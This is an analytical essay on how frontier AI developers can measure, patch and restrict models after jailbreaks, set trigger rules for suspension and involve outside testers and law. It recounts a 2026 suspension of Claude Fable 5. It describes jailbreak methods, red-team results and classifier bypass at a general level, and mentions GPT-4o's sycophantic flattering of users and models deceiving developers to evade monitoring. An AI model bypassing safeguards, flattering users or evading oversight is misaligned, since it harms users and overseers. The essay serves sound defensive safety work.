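Quick patching has since become part of real products. Anthropic's 2025 report on ASL-3 protections listed rapid response as a separate safeguard, alongside classifiers, offline monitoring and bounties, and included a section on its effectiveness. However, in *JailbreaksOverTime*, detectors retrained weekly kept up with gradual change but missed most attacks of a new type.

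Newer systems also use classifiers to check the model's answers or internal activity, in addition to the request. This should help with variants of a jailbreak, because however an attacker disguises the request, a useful answer still has to contain the dangerous information in some form.

In January 2026, testers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's classifiers in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts, according to CNAS, though they did find narrower ones. This is strong evidence, but rare failures are still possible. If red-teamers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, finding none in 1,700 hours is still compatible with a rate of one every 570 hours. Users of a popular product could spend that much time on jailbreaks in less than a week, although few would be as skilled.

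In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute developed an automated attack that works on closed models, and CNAS argues that it made jailbreaks easier to find again. When the institute tested Fable 5, it found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agents within days. The jailbreak was not universal, but the quick extension suggests that developers who fix a jailbreak in their chat product without checking their agents may soon have the same problem there.

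### Why a patch doesn't restore the control target by itself

A patch that blocks the reported jailbreak can still leave the safeguards far below the target. Suppose the jailbreak always worked before the patch and has reached people who account for 30% of the invented model's risk. Suppose also that the patch matches the best defence in RapidResponseBench, so the original jailbreak now works once in 240 attempts and altered versions work once in 15.

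| Situation | Effectiveness | Residual risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the jailbreak | 98% | 0.004 |
| Jailbreak in use, no patch | 68.6% | 0.063 |
| Patched, everyone tries the original once | 97.9% | 0.004 |
| Patched, everyone tries an altered version once | 96.0% | 0.008 |
| Patched, everyone tries 15 altered versions | 79.0% | 0.042 |

In the last row, each person has a 64% chance of finding at least one version that works (1 − (14/15)¹⁵). The example assumes that a version keeps working after it has worked once. Account bans would stop some people before their fifteenth attempt, and many would give up. Still, a developer that tested only the reported jailbreak would measure almost the original effectiveness, while the real figure could be 19 points lower. Rewording a patched jailbreak can take little effort, as Shen and colleagues found with ChatGPT.

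#### More blocked harmless requests

The errors that patches introduce also add up. If each patch blocks another 0.05% of harmless requests, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day wrongly blocks 500 more a day after one patch and 5,000 more a day after ten. Customers complain, and eventually someone loosens the classifier.

Loosening a classifier can be the right decision. After launch, Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifiers so that they trigger on far fewer benign requests. A developer that does this should retest every jailbreak it has patched, because the stricter setting may have been blocking some of them. It is better to set a limit on new false positives before training a patch, when nobody is under pressure to accept the result.

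#### Old jailbreaks that return

Retraining a classifier on new attacks can make it worse at catching old ones, and a new model version may not include earlier fixes. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from FAR.AI, describes an extreme case in which a public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026. DeepSeek could have found this before release by running that one known prompt. Low-skill attacks on the model succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every dangerous subject tested.

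The easiest protection is a permanent library of every jailbreak the developer has confirmed, with some variants of each. The developer can run the whole library automatically after any change to the model or its classifiers. These tests can't show that the safeguards stop new attacks, but they should catch changes that make a forgotten jailbreak work again.

### What to measure before closing the incident

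The hypothetical developer would need to try the reported jailbreak about 300 times, with every attempt failing, to show that its patch blocks the jailbreak at least 99% of the time. To show that the jailbreak succeeds no more than once in 240 attempts, it would need about 720 attempts, again with every one failing.

The developer should test the patch separately on variants of the jailbreak. A different language model should write the test variants than wrote the training variants, because the classifier may have learned patterns specific to the first model's writing. The developer should also give a red team full knowledge of the original jailbreak and several days to try to break the patch.

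| What to measure | How | When the invented developer can close the incident |
|---|---|---|
| The reported jailbreak | 300 attempts across many harmful requests | No successes |
| Variants | New versions from a different generator, and a red team that knows the original | The red team finds no reliable version, and the remaining successes fit within the headroom |
| Earlier jailbreaks | The full library | No old jailbreak works again |
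| Harmless requests | Recent real traffic, with extra borderline requests on the same subject | False positives stay within the limit set before training |
| Other routes | The same attacks through developer interfaces, partners' products, agents and any older model that answers blocked requests | Every route passes |
| Overall effectiveness | A new estimate with the patch in place | The lower bound is above 95% |
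| Exposure | Stored conversations, from first use to the last successful attempt | The developer has added the days to the year's total |

The developer can close the incident after two weeks without a successful variant, but should keep looking because widely shared jailbreaks can circulate for months. An automatic search can keep checking for similar conversations, and the developer can reopen the incident if the jailbreak succeeds in one of them.

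The last two rows of the table affect each other. The incident in the timeline used 3.75 of the 11.2 days allowed for the year, which would normally leave more than a week. But if effectiveness after the patch is 96% instead of 98%, the limit for a whole year is only 3.8 days. The patched model would still meet its 95% target, yet if this happened early in the year, another universal jailbreak lasting even a few hours would push the year's risk over the tolerance.

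## Deciding when to restrict or withdraw a model

Retraining a classifier can take days, and a patched model can still miss its control target. Until the developer has a better fix, it has to limit what people can do with the model. Withdrawing it from everyone is the most drastic option, and several milder steps may be enough.

### From stricter filters to suspension

| Step | How fast it acts | What it costs users | When it fails |
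|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter classifier threshold | Minutes to hours | The classifier blocks more harmless requests | The jailbreak makes a harmful request look completely harmless |
| Routing risky requests to a weaker model | Minutes to hours, if the weaker model is already running | Worse answers on some subjects | The classifier misses the request, or the weaker model is dangerous too |
| Switching off a feature, such as web search or running code | Hours | Work that depends on the feature stops | The jailbreak works without the feature |
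| Limiting access to vetted users | Hours with a list ready, weeks without one | Everyone else loses the capability | Attackers get hold of a vetted account |
| Returning to an earlier version | About a day | Users lose later improvements | The earlier version has the same weakness |
| Suspension | Hours | Users lose the whole model | Attackers already have the answers they need, or an equally good substitute |

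The times for a rollback and a suspension come from two real cases described below. The others are rough estimates. None of these steps affects copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

A stricter threshold works best against minor jailbreaks. Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this extra blocking a safety margin. A jailbreak may get some of those requests answered without getting answers to dangerous ones. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. Routing depends on the same classifier, so a jailbreak that the classifier can't detect defeats both routing and the stricter threshold.

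Vetted access needs the most preparation. In June 2026 Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it responded to a government order about foreigners by cutting off Americans too.

### A trigger rule for the invented model

Suppose the invented developer runs 1,000 automated attack attempts a week. As in the earlier calculations, the share it blocks stands for effectiveness, and the attempts are independent. It could adopt this rule before launch:

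| Decision | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Headroom is below two points (31 or more successful attacks) | Repeats the test within two days and looks for the cause |
| Restriction | The 95% lower confidence bound is under the 95% target (39 or more successful attacks) | Tightens the classifier and routes risky requests to a weaker model the same day, then limits access if the next test also fails |
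| Suspension | A universal jailbreak would use up the year's exposure budget before a fix is ready, even with milder steps in place | Suspends the model within hours on every affected route |
| Restoring access | The lower bound is above 96% in two tests in a row (at most 29 successful attacks in each), and the jailbreak has passed the tests for closing an incident | Restores access in stages, starting with vetted users |

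Under the exposure budget, the safeguards can be broken for up to 11.2 days a year. Suppose an earlier jailbreak has used 3.75 of those days, a new one has been circulating for two, and the retrained classifier won't be ready for another seven. The total would be 12.75 days, which exceeds the budget, so the developer has to act. If limiting access to vetted users shut out people who account for nine-tenths of the risk, the seven days would count as only 0.7, and the total would be 6.45. A developer with a vetting system ready could therefore restrict access instead of suspending the model.

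The condition for restoring access is stricter than the condition for restricting it. Otherwise, a model close to the limit would switch between restricted and available because of chance variation in test results. The stricter condition also requires the developer to show that the fix has restored some margin from the limit.

The developer must recalculate the numbers whenever the control target changes. If the unsafeguarded risk doubles, the target becomes 97.5%, and even the launch result of 98% would trigger a restriction because its lower bound, 97.1%, is below the target.

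### False alarms

If the safeguards are still 98% effective, a test of 1,000 attempts gives a false warning about 1.3% of the time. With weekly tests, that is about two false warnings every three years, and the developer has to repeat the test after each one. A false restriction would happen about once in 10,000 tests.

Small tests cause far more false alarms. With 200 attempts, five successful attacks are enough to bring the lower bound under 95%, and safeguards that are 98% effective have a 37% chance of letting through at least five. A developer using this rule with small tests would soon be restricting its model unnecessarily every few weeks, and would probably abandon the rule.

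Some restrictions will also come before the risk exceeds the tolerance. At a true effectiveness of 96%, residual risk is 0.008 a year, which is acceptable, but nearly 60% of the weekly tests would still trigger a restriction. This happens because the developer has to prove that the model is safe enough, and it is a good reason to make the first restrictions mild.

Reports from outside can be false alarms too. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic rejected the hacker's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5, saying that some of the published answers had not come from that model and the rest contained only general, public information. If any public claim triggered a suspension, anyone could shut down a model by posting one. But if only the developer can confirm a jailbreak, it can avoid a suspension by disputing the report. One solution is a deadline of, say, 24 hours, after which the developer treats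 the report as real unless an outside tester has rejected it.

### Who decides, and why in advance

Under Anthropic's February 2026 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what it means for a model's deployment. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the decision if it depends heavily on the risk that competitors' models already pose. This process suits a report that takes weeks to write, but a jailbreak may be discovered outside working hours, so someone on call needs the authority to restrict the model without asking permission.

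The invented developer could let its on-call safety lead impose any restriction up to suspension, and require the chief executive to give the board written reasons for overruling a restriction. Restoring access could require two signatures, including one from someone with no responsibility for revenue. Mistakes would then tend to be short, unnecessary restrictions, which are easier to reverse than a large-scale harm.

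The developer should decide the numbers before launch. Afterwards, customers will depend on the model and staff will have spent months building it, so everyone involved will have strong reasons to interpret an ambiguous result favourably. Writing the rule in advance also lets customers know what might happen and arrange a substitute. The developer can still change the rule, but should do so between incidents and publish the change.

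### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic and the US government had no such rule in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. A company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected.

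Anthropic and the government already distrusted each other. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute over military uses of Anthropic's models and another over access to Mythos. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency reportedly wanted emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

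Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the bypass within two days of the launch and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials on another subject. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

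Accounts of what happened on 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the threat. White House adviser David Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

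At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone.

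Talks in Washington had stalled by 16 June. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of named organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier for Fable 5, which blocks Amazon's technique over 99% of the time but produces more false positives. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after about 18 days.

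As conditions of the return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report.

#### The government's grounds and Anthropic's reply

The government gave its reasons piecemeal. Lutnick's letter cited laws on technology that could help a foreign military's intelligence services. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level set by Mythos, which would explain why the order applied only to Anthropic. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision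 was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic replied that the bypass had not unlocked any unusual capability. In Anthropic's tests, three less capable models found the same software vulnerabilities, and eight models, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic also argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so if governments required every developer to withdraw a model over such a jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop.

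The comparison is good evidence that the reported results were not dangerous. It does not show how much further a skilled attacker could have taken the same technique, which may have been what worried officials. Researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, later examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but only Anthropic has reported this assessment publicly. The government has published nothing comparable to support its view.

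#### Outside views

Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the response was far out of line with the findings. She thought the model had given the kind of help defenders need. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident, and that none of this would have happened if the company had "moved to fix or pause access".

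Lawyers disagreed about the order's legality. Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible but doubted that using a model on a US company's servers counts as an export. He urged Congress to create a process with real standards. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the order's breadth unprecedented and noted that outsiders could not tell why the government had singled out Anthropic.

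Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, considered export controls a blunt tool for a service that runs on domestic servers. Officials had reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Reddie argued that no developer can currently meet that standard, and that insisting on it might rule out useful frontier models.

### What an agreed trigger would have changed

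Under the invented developer's rule, Amazon's report would have led to a patch and a new measurement. The jailbreak was narrow, so the developer would not have suspended the model unless further testing showed that the jailbreak worked much more widely. While testers checked this, the developer could have blocked more requests of the same kind and sent them to a weaker model. Anthropic eventually did something very similar. If both sides had accepted this step on 12 June, users might have had a few days of extra false positives instead of 18 days without the model.

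An agreed trigger would also have required Anthropic to act. The company seems to have spent that Friday arguing that the jailbreak was minor, while officials wanted a fix or a pause. A rule requiring some temporary restriction within a day of any confirmed bypass would have given officials a response without Anthropic having to concede that the bypass was serious.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked many of the questions that such an agreement would have answered. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asks what evidence the department relied on, whether it had tested other models by the same standard and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first. It also asks what criteria would restore access and who would decide. Anthropic and the government had to negotiate those last two points while the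 model was offline.

A trigger could not have resolved the argument over which organisations should have Mythos, and officials who distrusted Anthropic might have distrusted its measurements too. An outside tester that both sides trust would therefore matter as much as the measurements. The order also covered Mythos 5, although a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards had little bearing on a model that vetted partners were already using with fewer safeguards.

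### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI voluntarily withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, which OpenAI recognised could endanger people's mental health.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early use and feedback had shown that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In 2024, Anthropic had similarly planned to change a model's prompting as a stopgap when a jailbreak patch was not ready.

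The rollback was easier than Fable 5's suspension in almost every way. OpenAI had caused the problem with a recent change, and it still had a version without that change. Users kept a working product, and no outside body had to approve its return. A rollback is less useful against a jailbreak, because the older version may be vulnerable to it too and may lack later patches.

OpenAI's decision to launch is more worrying. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but it did well on standard evaluations and users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so no sycophancy score could have triggered a delay. It launched the model because of the favourable results and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the evidence is a proxy measurement or testers' judgement. A trigger rule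 for safeguards should similarly let staff temporarily restrict a model over a danger that no existing test measures.

### The case against automatic withdrawal

#### Defenders lose their tools

Security teams find and fix flaws with the same models that attackers use to exploit them. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that more than 100 security leaders and experts urged the government to restore access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. One executive argued that policies restrict defenders but not attackers, who probably have frontier models or something almost as good. Suspending a model during a wave of attacks could therefore increase the harm.

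A staged restriction would avoid much of this. Defenders on a vetted list can keep the full model while the public gets a weaker one. The government's approval of 26 June restored Mythos 5 to vetted defenders first. But vetting favours large organisations that officials and developers already know, and the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that limited access concentrates control over AI in a few powerful companies. Developers that plan to restrict access in stages should therefore let small security firms and volunteers who maintain open software apply for vetting before an incident.

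#### Users move to weaker safeguards

Some people who lose access will switch to another model, which may be less well protected. How much this weakens the effect of a restriction or withdrawal depends on what the other model can do. Suppose a universal jailbreak is circulating and the invented developer suspends its model for ten days. The suspension prevents about 0.0055 expected harms (0.2 × 10 ÷ 365), more than half the year's tolerance. If attackers who account for 60% of the risk can get the same help elsewhere, it prevents only about 0.0022.

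The objection is therefore strongest when substitutes are equally capable, which Anthropic said was true for everything in Amazon's report. It is weaker for abilities that only the suspended model has, because attackers who switch lose those abilities. Sending blocked requests to the developer's own older model also gives ordinary users less reason to leave. AEI's *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* argues that a government that restricts one model and cannot explain why similar ones stay available will lose the trust and cooperation it needs in the next crisis.

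#### Commercial pressure

Withdrawing a model is expensive. Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public when it lost its newest models. A rule that automatically withdrew a model after every failed test would give the developer a reason to test less, grade leniently or dispute each report it received. The developer could then end up knowing less about its safeguards.

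This problem is serious, but it is worse when decisions are made case by case, because the pressure is greatest once a model is earning money. The rule can remove some ways to cheat by fixing the number of attempts and the grader in advance, counting a missed test as a failed one, and giving outsiders a way to report jailbreaks directly to the person on call. Mild early steps also help, because a team is less likely to hide a bad result that leads to a week of extra false positives than one that takes the product off the market.

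Together, the objections suggest making the warning and the first restrictions automatic, but leaving more room for judgement on suspension. If the suspension condition is met, the model should go offline unless a senior person explains in writing why suspension would do more harm than good.

### What Anthropic's change to its pause commitments means

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise that had covered deploying dangerous models as well as training them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old system as a binary trigger and the new one as more flexible.

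Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Anthropic also found its capability thresholds harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. And some of the protections that Anthropic had anticipated in its old policy for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

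The February policy retained two promises to delay development or deployment, both for models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. One applies if Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The other applies if all its relevant competitors can make such a case and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs. Neither promise covers a jailbreak of a model already released. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but outsiders cannot tell from the clarification when it would.

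Critics saw Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy as a broken promise. The commentator TheZvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now consider all such commitments from AI companies worthless. That goes too far, since Anthropic did put stronger safeguards in place under the old policy. But the change shows that a company can rewrite a voluntary trigger before complying becomes burdensome. A trigger that customers or regulators are meant to rely on would be more credible in a contract or a law.

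Anthropic's reasons for the change are also weaker when applied to safeguards on a single product. A company that pauses development could lose its place among the leading developers, whereas one that makes a classifier stricter gets some complaints. And 39 successful attacks in 1,000 attempts is a clearer signal than a model's performance near a capability threshold, even if it is uncertain how much risk those attacks represent. A developer could therefore refuse to promise a pause in development and still publish a rule for restricting its deployed models.

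The February policy has no such rule. Anthropic can wait until its next Risk Report to disclose that a safeguard has weakened, so outsiders might learn of it only months after the company had decided whether to restrict the model.

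## Outside checks that the target is still met

The invented developer sets its own control target, runs its own re-tests and decides which answers count as harmful. It also loses revenue if the result is bad. Its trigger rule restricts the model after 39 successful attacks in 1,000 but not after 38, so whoever grades the last few borderline answers knows what each decision will cost the company. Even a scrupulous grader might lean towards the decision that protects revenue, and nobody outside the company could tell.

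Companies also miss problems that they would want to find. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security professionals, highlights Anthropic's disclosure that a gap in a classifier had lasted eleven months without the company noticing. Anthropic then raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low". A gap in one classifier may let through far less than a universal jailbreak, but eleven months is about 30 times as long as the invented model's safeguards can be broken in a year.

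### What an outsider needs

| What the outsider needs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The control target, with the tolerance and unsafeguarded risk behind it | A result of 96% means little, because it passes a target of 95% and fails one of 97.5% |
| The safeguard version and access route | The outsider may test a version that few customers use |
| Accounts that the developer won't ban | The tester spends the time opening new accounts |
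| Results over time, including failed and abandoned tests | The developer can publish only its good months |
| Incident records, with the dates each jailbreak started and stopped working | Nobody outside can work out the exposure time |

The first item requires tests with the safeguards switched off as well as on. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies must report both results, because the tests without safeguards show what the model could do and the tests with them show how well the safeguards contain it.

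Bans are one of the safeguards, and a tester can't measure their effect using accounts that are exempt from them. The tester therefore also needs some ordinary accounts, bought without telling the developer. With these, the tester can measure how much time an attacker loses to bans and check whether the exempt accounts get the same product as everyone else. The products can differ by accident, for example because of a configuration problem like the one in the UK AI Security Institute's test of GPT-5.5.

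An outside evaluator should also be able to report unwelcome findings without risking its income. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements and rules out evaluators who own shares in the company they evaluate. That doesn't settle who pays for the evaluation. If the developer pays and can choose another evaluator next year, the evaluator has a reason to be lenient, but few organisations can do months of skilled work for nothing. A multi-year contract with a fee that doesn't depend on the findings would reduce the problem.

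Company policies are mostly vague about when to involve outsiders. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five of these policies with international risk standards and recommended clear triggers for bringing in outside experts. The hypothetical developer could call in an outside tester whenever headroom falls below two points, and before restoring access it had restricted.

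### Government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute test leading models for their governments. They can draw on knowledge of real threats that private testers lack. Developers have let them attack safeguards before launch, and CAISI also examined Fable 5's old and new safeguards after the June suspension.

The most important way to check a control target is to repeat the same test on the same model while people are using it, and neither institute has published results from such repeated tests. The UK institute did report a 40-fold difference in attack times between two systems, but customers can't use that comparison because the institute didn't name the systems.

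CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which ordered the restrictions on Fable 5. This is useful because a bad test result can have consequences. But cooperation with CAISI is mostly voluntary, and a developer that expects a finding to lead to an export order has less reason to share information.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, describes how this dependence affects private testers. Some get days with a model before release instead of weeks. Researchers often share a single connection with a usage cap, so they can't finish large tests in time. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation nonprofit METR, said that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Tests are also getting more expensive. One firm that wanted to build a harder hacking benchmark would have had to buy unpublished software flaws for $50,000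 to $100,000 each.

Usage caps can make a test too small to check a target. If a tester gets only 100 attempts and the safeguards block 98 of them, the tester still can't show that the safeguards meet a 95% target.

Some of these limits ease after launch. Outside testers no longer have to finish before a release date, and anyone can buy access. They therefore need less cooperation from the developer than they did before launch, at least to test attacks on the version customers use.

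### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

FAR.AI ran an outside check in June and July 2026, testing the flagship models of four companies through their public developer interfaces (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. A program combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations.

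The full test set contained 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Trying every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team screened the attacks on small samples and used the full set only for those that passed. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one threat category.

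| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Over three-quarters of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5, and almost half were universal against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert mostly found more ways to exploit the same weak points, since random and chosen attacks did well in the same subjects.

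The counts for the two weaker models are probably too low. An answer counted as harmful only if three automated graders agreed. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the graders had missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. At those error rates, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the cut-off.

The zeros are harder to interpret because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which they expect to work best on well-defended systems, and tested chat but not agents. The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound on the cost for someone using their toolkit. The attacker in Clymer and colleagues' example has up to $30,000, so the test can't rule out that such a person would find a universal jailbreak even in the two strongest models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also says that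 the result is a lower bound and doesn't certify that a model is safe.

The comparison is therefore much better at showing that a model misses a control target than that it meets one. It shows differences between companies very well, because every model faced the same attacks. Until then, developers had mostly compared each model with their own previous one. The test can also track one company over time. In an earlier round, the expert's attacks on Grok 4.3 included ten universal jailbreaks for biology. Grok 4.5 had none for biology, but about as many or more in each of the other four subjects.

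FAR.AI plans to test new models as they come out and to add new attacks to its standard. Both are sensible, but a customer of Fable 5 would also want that model tested again next summer. If FAR.AI changes the set of attacks, it will have to run the old set too, or nobody will know whether a worse score comes from weaker safeguards or a harder test.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An outsider can also check a developer's reasoning instead of its product. METR did this for Anthropic several times in 2026, on very different terms. In September, METR (2026) published a summary of a pre-release check of Claude Mythos 5.1. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined one part of Anthropic's August risk report. The deepest review was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October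 2026* (2026), which measured how much faster the company's models were improving.

| Review | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1, September | The model for ten business days, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview | It could review and edit the summary |
| Misalignment, October | The internal version of the Risk Report | It could veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing |
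| Research acceleration, November | Benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers | It could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The November work led to the most useful catch. Anthropic's public report in August had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version stated this less firmly, giving a central estimate just below two and describing a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from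 the models in question was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public wording was close to true, but it understated the acceleration because it placed the company on the safe side of a threshold without mentioning the uncertainty. A developer could do the same with safeguards by describing a measured 95.3% as "above our 95% target." That description would be fair, but readers would want to know that the lower bound was 93%.

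An earlier review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR also judged that the report's evidence did not support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since. Reviews like this are useful even when the conclusion doesn't change, because the next decision may depend on the same survey.

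These reviews are slow, though. The November review covered models as they stood on 15 July, nearly four months earlier. That delay may be acceptable for tracking a trend in research speed, but a universal jailbreak can use up the invented model's yearly allowance in 11 days. Reviews can check whether a developer measures and responds properly, but catching the jailbreak requires constant testing.

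### What the law requires after launch

Suppose a universal jailbreak defeats the hypothetical model's safeguards for 30 days before the developer fixes it, with no known harm. The year's risk is then about twice the tolerance. Whether the developer has to tell anyone depends on where it operates.

| Law or code | Deadline or interval | Must the developer report the 30 days? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident | No |
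| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Independent audit every year from 2028 | Not because of the audit rule, though an auditor might find out |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days for serious incidents; updated risk report at least every six months for the most capable models | Yes, to the EU's AI Office, if the failure undermines the case for accepting the risk |

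#### California and New York

SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law defines four kinds of incident: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after the developer loses control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

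A jailbreak that nobody is known to have used for serious harm fits none of these. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk, but only for models they use internally. They have to publish a new transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model, but a jailbreak doesn't trigger this requirement because it doesn't change the model.

Two other parts of SB 53 could still expose the failure. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, so the hypothetical developer would risk breaking the law if it kept advertising 98% after measuring 93%. In most cases, though, it could legally say nothing about the drop. The law also protects certain employees who report a serious danger to the authorities.

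New York's RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further than California's law by counting a critical failure of technical controls as a safety incident if it gave clear evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak might well have qualified. The final law follows California's narrower definition, so New York gets the same kind of report as California, though it gets it sooner.

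#### Illinois

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. If the auditor checks only that a company followed its own published framework, a drop in safeguard effectiveness will count against the company only if the framework sets a minimum, and most don't. An annual audit could also come eleven months after a safeguard fails. Even so, an auditor who asked for the exposure dates of every confirmed jailbreak would learn more than any incident report in California or New York would contain.

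#### The EU code of practice

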